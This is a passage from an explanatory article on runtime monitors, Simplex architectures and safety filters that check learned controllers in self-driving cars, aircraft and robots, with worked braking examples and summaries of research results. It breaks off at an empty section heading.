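# Independent simple checks on learned controllers in safety-critical systems

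## What are learned controllers, and what is an independent check?

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, whereas a conventional controller follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Learned controllers steer cars, fly drones and move robot arms, often because nobody knows how to write good rules for tasks like recognising a pedestrian in heavy rain. They can perform very well on average and still fail in rare situations that did not come up in testing. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. A common precaution in such systems is an independent check, which is a small, separate program or test that catches particular failures of the learned controller without matching its skill.

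Independent checks on controllers are older than self-driving cars. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a secondary one, which uses the control laws of the earlier 747 and keeps the aircraft within that older design's limits. Learning makes the main controller far harder to verify, so showing that the machine is safe depends more on the parts around it.

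### The control loop

Every controller, learned or not, works in a loop. Sensors measure the state of a physical system, such as a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The controller computes a command from those measurements, and actuators (brakes, motors, the moving surfaces of a wing) carry it out. The sensors then measure the new state and the cycle repeats, many times a second in a car. Each action changes both the surroundings and the observations behind the next decision, a point central to *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026). Errors can therefore compound. A car that brakes slightly late gets closer to the obstacle than it should, perhaps to a distance that its training data hardly cover, and the controller must compute the next command from there.

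A hand-written controller might use a single line of code to decide when a car should brake for a broken-down lorry: if the distance to the lorry is less than the stopping distance plus a margin, brake. A learned controller replaces some or all such lines with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs resemble good driving in recorded examples, or until they earn a high score in simulation. In an end-to-end controller, one trained model maps sensor data to actions or a planned path, and it may contain no separate braking rule.

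The best-known machines with learned controllers in 2026 are driverless taxis. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Autonomous cars typically use large neural networks to detect the road and the obstacles on it, but companies differ in how much of the rest of the driving is learned. In robotics, researchers train vision-language-action policies, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. OpenVLA is one of the policies that Gao and colleagues cover.

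### What training changes

Verifying a program means showing that it meets its specification. A reviewer can compare the one-line braking rule with its requirement, but the network that recognises the lorry has no comparable specification. Jackson and colleagues observe that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because nobody has a short, explicit statement of which images should produce which outputs. A verifier cannot use a requirement such as "detect all obstacles" to decide whether a particular grid of pixels contains an obstacle.

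Developers fall back on test scores, which are averages and don't show whether an error is random or repeatable. Suppose a car responds correctly to 9,999 of 10,000 recorded obstacles, a score of 99.99%. The one error may be random, in which case the car fails about once in 10,000 encounters. But if the missed obstacle was the only overturned lorry in the recordings, the car could fail at every overturned lorry it meets. Repeatable failures do occur. Jackson and colleagues mention Tesla owners who showed on social media that their own cars repeated mistakes that had ended in fatal accidents.

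The gap widens when the network is one part of a larger machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, or that it fails safely when conditions differ from those in training. Information about uncertainty can be lost at each step from sensor to network to planner to brakes. For example, a perception network that assigns a 60% probability to an object being a lorry may send the planner the label "lorry" without the probability, or send nothing.

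Changes to a learned controller are also harder to review. When a programmer edits a hand-written controller, ordinary tools list the lines that changed, and a reviewer can ask what each change does. Retraining may shift most of the weights slightly, and nobody can tell from the new weights which obstacles the car will now treat differently. New weights need fresh validation before release, as Gao and colleagues note, even if the retraining was meant to fix one small fault.

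### Why test driving cannot settle rare failures

The obvious way to test whether a self-driving car is safe is to drive it a great deal and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that would take.

Let F be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile, the same for every mile. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If a fleet has a clean record over n miles, and (1 − F)ⁿ is 5% or less, then a fleet with a crash rate of F or worse would have had at most one chance in twenty of doing so well. Its operator can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

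n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / F,

where the approximation holds because F is tiny. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n comes to about 275 million miles. A hundred cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

That is the best case, with no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate of about this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with some 96 deaths, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The requirement grows as the cars improve, since a lower F means a larger n. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they require less testing. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles as the benchmark, the same formula gives under 4 million miles without a reported injury. Civil aviation requires more testing than driving does. *Run Time Assurance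 for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual limit for catastrophic failures as one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is now close to the 275 million in the RAND report, but this doesn't mean the question will soon be closed. The evidence is strong for injuries. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes in its own study. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's averages as 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06,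 over roughly 50 million miles. Outsiders can make this comparison only because Waymo volunteers its mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies must report crashes but not miles, so nobody can compute a crash rate for firms that don't disclose their mileage.

Waymo, however, considers its mileage too small for a statistical test of deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The crash appears in the federal data in the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Whether it counts as a failure of the Waymo car is debatable. If it does, the formula for a record with no failures no longer applies, and the one that allows for one failure requires about 435 million miles instead of 275 million.

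The larger problem is that the 271.3 million miles were driven on many different releases of software and hardware. Jackson and colleagues take the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence, so the count starts again at zero. At Waymo's reported pace of 4 million miles a week, driving 275 million miles on one frozen version would take about 69 weeks, during which the company could not correct any faults. Waymo argues that pooling miles across releases is acceptable because safety researchers routinely pool data, for instance when they combine several manufacturers' automatic brakes in one study. Pooling is a fair way to measure how a technology has performed so far, but it is a weaker guide to how the next release will perform. Old miles give some evidence about a new version if it behaves like the old ones, but engineers can't tell how similar the versions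 are by inspecting the weights.

Averages over a whole fleet also don't show in which situations failures occur. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised aggregate safety dashboards as possible public relations material that plays down edge cases. Even dashboards published in good faith can hide such cases, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still never detect one kind of obstacle.

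### Hazards, monitors and fallbacks

In the example of the car and the lorry, the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm unless something intervenes. If the lorry is 60 metres ahead and the learned controller keeps accelerating, that is a hazard, even though no harm has occurred yet. A check is any test, on a component or on the whole system, that can reveal an error or a hazard. A monitor is a check that runs during operation and can raise an alarm or take control away from the learned controller. If it takes control away, the fallback controller takes over, which in this case is a simple program that only brakes to a stop.

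A recoverable state is one from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. A car that needs 40 metres to stop is in a recoverable state when it has 60 metres left, but not when it has 30. A system can leave the recoverable states before it breaks any safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the extreme example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no rule because it has not hit the wall, but can no longer avoid it by braking. A monitor that waits for a rule to be broken would act too late, so it has to intervene while the state is still recoverable. Its designers can calculate when to intervene from the stopping distance and the delays in the machine.

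Engineers use the term "run-time assurance" for the combination of an unverified controller, a monitor and a fallback. Some monitors only switch between the two controllers. A safety filter instead changes the unsafe command, often as little as possible. For example, it can ease off a car's accelerator early so that the car never needs emergency braking.

Two numbers describe a monitor's performance. Coverage is the share of the hazards arising under a given controller that the monitor detects and averts. If the car's controller produces 1,000 hazards over some period and the monitor stops the car in time in 950 of them, coverage is 95%, and the other 50 are missed hazards. A hazard counts as missed if the monitor brakes too late and the car still hits the lorry, even at a lower speed. Coverage is defined for a given controller because different controllers cause different hazards, and a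 monitor that works well when one controller brakes late may not help when another swerves.

A false alarm is an alarm or intervention when no hazard was present, as when the monitor stops the car for a drifting plastic bag. False alarms can be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway may be hit from behind. Most driving is uneventful, so a monitor has far more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to prevent an accident. Coverage and false alarm figures mean little separately, because a monitor can achieve full coverage by never letting the car move and avoid all false alarms by never intervening.

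### Monitors, component tests and split designs

This kind of monitor checks the whole system from outside. It compares the car's speed and distance with what the brakes can do, and the check does not depend on how the learned controller arrived at its command. Hobbs and colleagues consider this the monitor's main advantage, because a more complex controller does not make the monitor harder to verify. They add that a monitor should supplement some confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it.

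A component test examines one part away from the road. Car makers, for example, have long measured the inflation time and fill capacity of curtain airbags in the laboratory at various temperatures and impacts. Kalra and Paddock use this example to show what is possible when a part is simple and its working conditions are easy to define. To test the learned car's perception network, an engineer could show it a thousand pictures of lorries at known distances and compare its estimates with the true distances. This might reveal in minutes that the network overestimates distances at dusk, an error that could stay hidden for millions of miles on the road until a lorry broke down at dusk. But a component that passes may still fail in combination with the others, and a test finds only errors for which somebody knows the right answer.

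A split design lets people inspect the parts of a controller. The developer divides the controller into, for example, one part that locates obstacles, one that plans a path and one that works the brakes, with readable information passing between them. Gao and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen a poor grip, or moved too late, and only evidence from the separate parts can show which of these happened.

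Each part of a split design can have a contract that states what it may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. The obstacle finder's contract might assume daylight and a clean lens, and guarantee distances correct to within 2 metres. The braking part's contract might assume an error of at most 2 metres, and guarantee a stop at least 3 metres short of the lorry. If the car stops too close, engineers can find out which guarantee failed. In a research agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose contracts that also require a perception component to pass on its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which its answer holds, and to report "unknown" when it has no good answer. They say a written contract is not enough by itself, and would combine it with tests and with a monitor that can hand over to a verified safe controller.

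### What "simple" and "independent" mean, and what they cost

A check is simple when it is small enough to analyse fully, which for Jackson and colleagues means by exhaustive testing or by formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. A braking rule of a few dozen lines is small enough to verify, but larger programs can take years of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. Careful development is expensive even without a proof. NASA's flight software costs over $1,000 per line, compared with $10 to $50 for ordinary programs. They doubt that verifying the machine learning in a car is feasible at any cost, and five years later Zheng and colleagues still report severe problems in scaling verification to large models.

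A check is independent if it does not fail for the same reasons as the controller. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes both fail at once. For example, low sun can blind both if they rely on the same camera. Giving the check a separate radar removes that cause, but it does not help if the same team designed both to assume that stationary objects on a motorway are always signs or bridges, because the mistake is then in the requirement. If the check uses the distance computed by the learned network, a proof of its braking rule gives little assurance, because when the network misses an obstacle, neither the controller nor the check will brake. The safety that a check adds depends on how often it fails at the same time as the controller, and multiplying their separate failure rates is not enough to find this.

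Independence and simplicity both have drawbacks. Independence may require another sensor, another power supply and a team that works from its own reading of the requirements, and every added part can break down or raise false alarms. A simple check is also worse at telling hazards from harmless objects. A short program that brakes for any solid radar echo will also brake for harmless ones, and raising its threshold will make it miss a motorcycle. Better perception would reduce both kinds of error, but Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor with perception that good would be too complex to verify, and the reason for using a simple monitor was that it could be verified.

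## How does a simple monitor know when to take over?

A monitor has to take over from a learned controller early enough for the fallback to succeed. If it acts much earlier, the machine loses the benefit of the learned controller. Many designs for this problem descend from the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994 for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines. A Simplex monitor relies on a model of how the machine moves and a description of the states from which the fallback can recover.

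### The Simplex architecture

The architecture has an untrusted controller, a verified fallback controller, a monitor and a switch. They repeat the same steps in every control period, which in a car may last a tenth of a second:

1. The sensors measure the state of the machine.
2. The learned controller proposes a command, and the fallback computes its own.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the proposed command would produce by the next period.
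4. If that state is recoverable, the switch sends the learned controller's command to the actuators. If it is not, the switch sends the fallback's command.

Only the fallback, the monitor and the switch need verification. The untrusted controller can be a neural network or even a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system in which it is an F-16 pilot, and the fallback pulls the fighter out of a dive when the pilot does not.

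*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable states of a given fallback as the largest set R of safe states from which the fallback's command always leads to another state in R. If the fallback takes over inside R, it can therefore keep the machine safe indefinitely.

The set of recoverable states, R, depends on the fallback as well as on the machine. A car whose fallback can steer around an obstacle has more recoverable states than one whose fallback can only brake.

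### The last safe moment

Suppose the machine is in R now. The monitor acts once per control period, so any command it allows will run until the next period. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s after one period under command a. If f(s, a) is in R, the monitor can allow the command, because the fallback will still work if the monitor switches to it next period. If f(s, a) is outside R, the monitor must switch to the fallback now. The same reasoning applies in every later period, so a machine that starts in R never leaves it.

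Some monitors measure only the state and have no access to the command. They have to allow for the worst one:

keep the learned controller only if f(s, a) is in R for every command a that the actuators can carry out.

For example, a car approaching a stationary lorry at 15 m/s (54 km/h) might have a fallback controller that brakes at 6 m/s², starting 0.2 seconds after the switch. The car covers 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres during the delay. The braking distance from speed v at deceleration b is v²/(2b), which here is 225/12 = 18.75 metres. The car therefore needs 21.75 metres to stop.

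A monitor that switches only when it measures 21.75 metres or less can switch too late. It might measure 21.8 metres and allow one more command, which in the worst case is full throttle. If the control period is 0.1 seconds and the engine can accelerate the car at 2 m/s², the car travels another 1.51 metres and reaches 15.2 m/s. It then needs 15.2 × 0.2 = 3.04 metres for the delay and 15.2²/12 = 19.25 metres for braking. The three distances add up to 23.8 metres, so the monitor must switch no later than that. This assumes that the throttle closes at the moment of the switch; if the engine kept pulling during the delay, the total would be 24.9 metres.

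All of these figures assume a dry road. If rain halves the braking to 3 m/s², the simple stopping distance rises from 21.75 to 40.5 metres, and the switching distance from 23.8 to about 43 metres. A monitor still set for a dry road would switch at 23.8 metres, and in the worst case the car would hit the lorry at 10.7 m/s (39 km/h). This could happen even if the proof of the monitor contained no error, because its assumption about friction would be false. Hobbs and colleagues note more generally that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from it.

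The standard remedy is to model a range of possible behaviour and require safety across all of it. If the designers assume that braking may be anywhere between 3 and 6 m/s², the monitor must always switch at 43 metres. But a driver who brakes gently for a red light, at 3 m/s², needs only 37.5 metres after touching the pedal, so a monitor set for the worst road would interfere with ordinary stops on a dry one. Designers can narrow the range by measuring friction, but that measurement can also fail.

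### Finding the recoverable states

The car's recoverable states follow from one line of algebra, but most machines have no such formula. Phan and colleagues list three ways to build the switching rule:

- The designers can shrink R by the greatest distance that the state can move in one period, and switch whenever the machine leaves the smaller region.
- If the machine behaves predictably, the monitor can simulate one period under the proposed command and test whether the result is in R.
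- If it does not, the monitor can compute the whole set of states that the machine might reach within the period, and switch if any of them is outside R.

Engineers call the computation of such sets reachability analysis. Its most general form, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, solves a partial differential equation to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a car described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points, while an aircraft model with 16 variables needs 10³². *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem persists even on graphics processors.

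Reachable sets are much faster to compute when the dynamics are simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) computed them for seven simulated robots moving in a plane, with 28 variables in all. They represented each set as a zonotope, a many-sided shape that a computer can quickly transform using linear equations. A laptop took about 1.5 milliseconds to bound the robots' future positions under sensor error, and about 2 milliseconds with small disturbances added at every step.

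### Filters that correct the command

Many safety filters, which correct a command instead of switching controllers, use a control barrier function. This function, h, is positive inside a safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If we ignore the brake delay, a suitable choice for the car is h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the lorry. Here h is the number of metres that would be left after full braking.

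The filter allows h to shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. In each period it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh and the limits of the actuators.

Here u_des is the command that the learned controller wants, u is the command that the actuators receive, and γ is a constant that sets how early the filter begins to act. For the car, the condition works out as a limit on acceleration, a ≤ b(γh/v − 1). With b = 6 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, a car travelling at 15 m/s faces these limits:

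| Distance to the lorry | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 38.75 m | 20 m | +2 m/s² (full throttle) |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 26.25 m | 7.5 m | −3 m/s² (half braking) |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter leaves the command alone as long as it respects the limit, and otherwise substitutes the limit itself.

The hard part is finding h. Yin and colleagues say that constructing a valid barrier function takes considerable manual effort and restrictive assumptions. A poorly chosen h can require more braking than the brakes can deliver, and then the optimisation problem has no solution. Mehmood and colleagues point out that the filter can become unsafe if this happens during operation.

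A related function, the barrier certificate, can also improve a switching monitor. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* uses one to prove that a fallback is safe, then automatically derives from it a switching rule that takes little computation. The tests used simulated microgrids, which are small local power grids, controlled by neural networks. When a neural network behaved unsafely, the monitor switched on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred, which suggests that relying on a proof need not make the monitor intervene far too early.

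A predictive safety filter needs no barrier function. It searches for a complete plan in every period. In the version that Yin and colleagues describe, for machines with linear dynamics, the problem is

minimise ‖û − u₀‖², subject to xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ for k = 0, …, N − 1, with every state and command within its limits and x_N in a safe final set.

The vector û is the learned controller's command, A and B describe the machine, and N is the number of steps in the plan. The filter looks for the first command u₀ closest to û from which a safe plan still exists. A car's final set might contain the states in which it stands still. The machine carries out u₀, discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again in the next period. Solving it takes substantial computing time that is hard to predict, which is a drawback because a control loop has a fixed deadline.

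### Shields during training

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from a reward, so it will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. Researchers call a safety filter that stops these actions a shield. One well-known method builds the shield automatically from a written safety rule and a model of the machine. As Phan and colleagues note, this method applies to systems with a finite number of states and actions, so a continuous machine such as a car first needs a coarse finite model.

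A controller trained with a shield can also learn the wrong behavior. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pole, using two learning algorithms for a million time steps each. In one version, a fallback replaced every unrecoverable action, and the algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm learned from the unrecoverable action itself, with a large penalty, and the simulated run then ended safely.

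They then tested the trained controllers on their own from 1,000 starting positions. Those that learned from replacements produced an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Those that learned from penalties produced none in 500 steps. The task is simple, but the explanation probably applies more widely. Training doesn't discourage bad actions if the controller never encounters their consequences, so a shield that only replaces those actions during training has to stay in place afterwards.

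### When nobody can prove the fallback safe

Classic Simplex requires a verified fallback controller. Mehmood and colleagues explain that engineers can compute one directly if the machine's dynamics and safety limits are linear, but that no direct method exists for the nonlinear case. Their Black-Box Simplex doesn't require either controller to be verified, because the monitor checks a concrete backup plan in every period.

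The learned controller proposes a command. The fallback, which may be another neural network, proposes a sequence of commands that begins with that command and ends with the machine in a safe state, such as a car parked at the roadside. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and the machine carries out its first command. If the sequence is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the last sequence the monitor stored.

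The safety proof is by induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces a stored plan only with another safe one, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. The proof depends on the first plan, the monitor and the accuracy of the model, but it doesn't require either controller to be correct. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the proof, so Mehmood and colleagues add a theorem about usefulness. The learned controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

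Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft, each modelled with 16 variables. The aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre at the same height, at 807 feet per second. The main controller ignored the other aircraft. The fallback consisted of neural networks that compress an existing collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu. Researchers have mostly analysed that system for encounters between two aircraft, but the team deliberately used it for more. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet, and the first stored plan was for all the aircraft to circle clockwise for ever.

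When the networks alone flew three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks alone caused wide detours, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone failed again, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

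These are a few symmetrical scenarios, and the monitor predicted each flight with the same kind of model that stood in for the real aircraft. The results show that the logic works when the model is right, but not how it would handle wind or faulty sensors. Computing time may also limit the method. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, a single processor handling 15 aircraft in turn could look only about 7 seconds ahead in the 2 seconds between decisions. Faster code or more processors would help, and if a check ran out of time, the aircraft would follow their stored plan.

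### Handing control back

In the classic design, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over. That may suit a car that has stopped at the roadside, but not a robot that still has a job to finish. If the monitor returns control to the learned controller as soon as the state is recoverable, the machine may switch back and forth many times a second. The condition for returning control therefore has to be stricter than the condition for taking over.

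In Neural Simplex, Phan and colleagues use a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 m/s. The monitor takes over from the learned controller if the next command would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. This threshold is the sum of the 0.2 metres the rover needs to brake from full speed, a safety distance of 0.2 metres, and 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between the sensors. The monitor returns control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch for the next few control periods. Alternatively, the system can simulate the learned controller for some time ahead and return control if it would not trigger the monitor.

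Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in charge. The network continues to propose commands, but they go only to a simulation, which penalises the unrecoverable ones. The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs. The fallback was in control for about 71,000 time steps, and the network was updated once at each step. Before retraining, the network on its own triggered the switching condition in 100 of 1,000 test runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it triggered the condition in 8 and reached its target in 970. Another 3 million samples of ordinary training helped less, presumably because the interventions occurred in situations that the network handled badly. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the results don't show how well the improvement would carry over to a new course.

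A second test involved a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its fallback can only turn the pump off, because it cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. A state is therefore recoverable only if the insulin already in the body will not push blood glucose below 4 mmol/L. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none after 61 retraining updates.

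### Simplex on real machines

Physical machines also have to deal with delays, slippery floors and software crashes. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built the architecture into a balancing pendulum and a four-wheeled rover. In both, one processor board ran two isolated partitions, one with the neural network under ordinary Linux and the other with the monitor and the fallback. Only the monitor's partition had access to the motors.

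The pendulum is a pole that balances on the end of a rotating arm. Its state x is two angles and their rates of change. Nesti and colleagues used an optimisation method to find a matrix P such that the fallback can recover every state with xᵀPx < 1. The value of xᵀPx is 0 when the pole is balanced and grows as the pole gets closer to falling. The monitor switches to the fallback when the value reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it drops below 0.1. Computing the value took at most 0.38 microseconds. When somebody pushed the pole, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor then switched to the fallback, which restored the balance before the network resumed control.

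This monitor departs from the rule derived above because it tests the current state instead of predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out because time and computing resources were short, and because the region inside xᵀPx < 1 is much smaller than the true recoverable region. They report that the omission never caused a failure. They also varied their model's parameters by 5% and found no unrecoverable state on the region's boundary, though they say that such sampling is not an absolute guarantee. The slowest of 10,000 round trips between the partitions took 3.98 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control period. To guard against late output, the monitor also checks that the network's output is fresh.

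The rover drove along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor used a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person released it. Nesti and colleagues set these values by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor, which would have made the textbook braking formula unreliable.

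They then deliberately commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and the zones slowed it in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds. When they doubled the network's speed commands to simulate a cyber-attack, the monitor cut the speed in the curves, and the rover reached the end of the corridor.

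The journal version, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), adds that the rover's monitor raised no false alarms and missed no obstacles in these experiments. The experiments were demonstrations of individual situations and give no failure rate for either machine. The network and the monitor also got their distances from the same lidar, so a lidar fault could give both of them wrong distances.

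### Filters that are themselves learned

All the filters described so far require somebody to write down the machine's state and how it changes, which is impractical if the only input is a camera image. Researchers have therefore begun to train neural networks as safety filters, but then the filter can be wrong as well as the controller. They can usually state only how often a learned filter errs, whereas a verified filter is safe in every state that its model covers.

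Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, show how such a statement works. Their network gives each proposed command a safety value, and a low value means danger. One step later, the filter compares that prediction with an updated value based on the new image. It uses its past overestimates to set a margin, and it allows a command only if the predicted value exceeds a threshold that includes this margin. The target error rate α controls the size of the margin through the rule

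αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the last overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Each error lowers αₜ, which widens the margin.

Over T steps, the share of errors differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(Tλ). In one experiment, Huriot and colleagues used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. If α₁ is also 0.2, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.017, so the margin may be too small in up to about 217 of them. An error means that the safety value turned out lower than the margin allowed for, not that a collision occurred. But the same network produces the updated value, so the guarantee does not cover obstacles that the network fails to recognise at all. The researchers call it a soft guarantee.

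In a simulated driving task with camera images, the car without a filter spent 287 of 1,000 steps in states that the network rated unsafe. A learned filter with a fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and the strictest adaptive filter reduced it to 20. But the filters also reduced the average number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the strictest adaptive filter.

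A learned filter can have a stronger guarantee if its structure is simple enough. Yin and colleagues keep the predictive filter's optimisation problem but learn its constraints by reinforcement learning, without a model of the machine. After training, they solve a second optimisation problem to find the worst case over all states in a chosen safe set and all possible commands from the main controller. If the worst case stays inside the set, the filter will always keep a machine that starts in the set inside it.

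This certificate holds only for linear dynamics, and verifying it requires the system matrices A and B, which training did not need. It also assumes that the filter solves its problem exactly in each period. Yin and colleagues found that about ten rounds of approximation are usually enough in practice, but the proof does not cover a filter that uses this shortcut. Learning can therefore do some of the design work, but an unconditional safety claim still requires a trusted model.

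### Where the check must sit

Even a correct switching rule gives no protection if the learned controller can override it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, describe this as a common mistake in the safety arguments for autonomous vehicles. Designers build separate driving and safety layers but develop only the safety layer to a strict standard. They assume that the driving layer will detect its own faults or stop sending commands when it fails, and that the safety layer will then take over.

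The monitor often checks for a heartbeat, a signal that the driving computer sends at regular intervals. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that a hardware timer may generate this signal. The timer can keep running after large parts of the driving software have crashed or begun to produce wrong results. The safety layer still receives the heartbeat, so it lets the vehicle follow a dangerous path. A self-test has a similar weakness. At best it shows that the software operates as designed, and the design itself may be unsafe.

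The same flaw can enter later, when engineers try to reduce false alarms. A simple monitor keeps large margins, so it may stop a car from entering an alley that is only slightly wider than the car. If engineers make the monitor rely on the learned controller's better perception to judge that the alley is safe, a fault in the controller can switch off the protection against that fault. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that designers have to accept either a simple monitor that forbids some safe actions or a more permissive one that needs more code developed to the strict standard.

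They suggest looking for such flaws by imagining that the untrusted part knows every detail of the design and tries to cause the worst possible harm. If it could succeed, it is safety-critical and needs the same rigour as the monitor. A car whose monitor checks only the distance ahead fails this test, because the learned controller could swerve into oncoming traffic.

Nesti and colleagues' rover does well on most of the test, since the network's commands reach the motors only through the monitor. Its side zones are weaker. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so to avoid constant false stops, they made these zones smaller than the braking distance at top speed would require. They considered this safe because the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s. But that limit was part of the untrusted side, and their own simulated attack removed it by doubling the speed.

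## How can a simple check judge a scene it cannot understand?

A braking rule needs the distance to the nearest obstacle, but no sensor measures that directly. A camera produces a grid of pixels, and a lidar produces thousands of points where its laser beams hit something. A program has to work out which pixels or points belong to a lorry and which belong to the road surface, a snowflake or a bridge. In a self-driving car, that program is usually the learned perception network, and a monitor that relies on it misses the same obstacles. A monitor that calculates distances independently has to do some of this interpretation itself.

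Jackson and colleagues describe the problem as a choice of two out of three desirable properties. A verifiable monitor is small enough to prove correct, a tolerant one intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous, and a sensitive one prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions instead of just making them less severe. In snow, for example, a short program that brakes when 10% of the lidar points lie within the stopping distance will miss a motorcycle that covers fewer points. With a lower threshold, it may brake for snowflakes.

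Existing products give up one of the properties. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception software. Jackson and colleagues have no proof that every conventional monitor must give up one of the properties, and researchers have looked for ways to avoid this tradeoff.

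### Detecting that something is there

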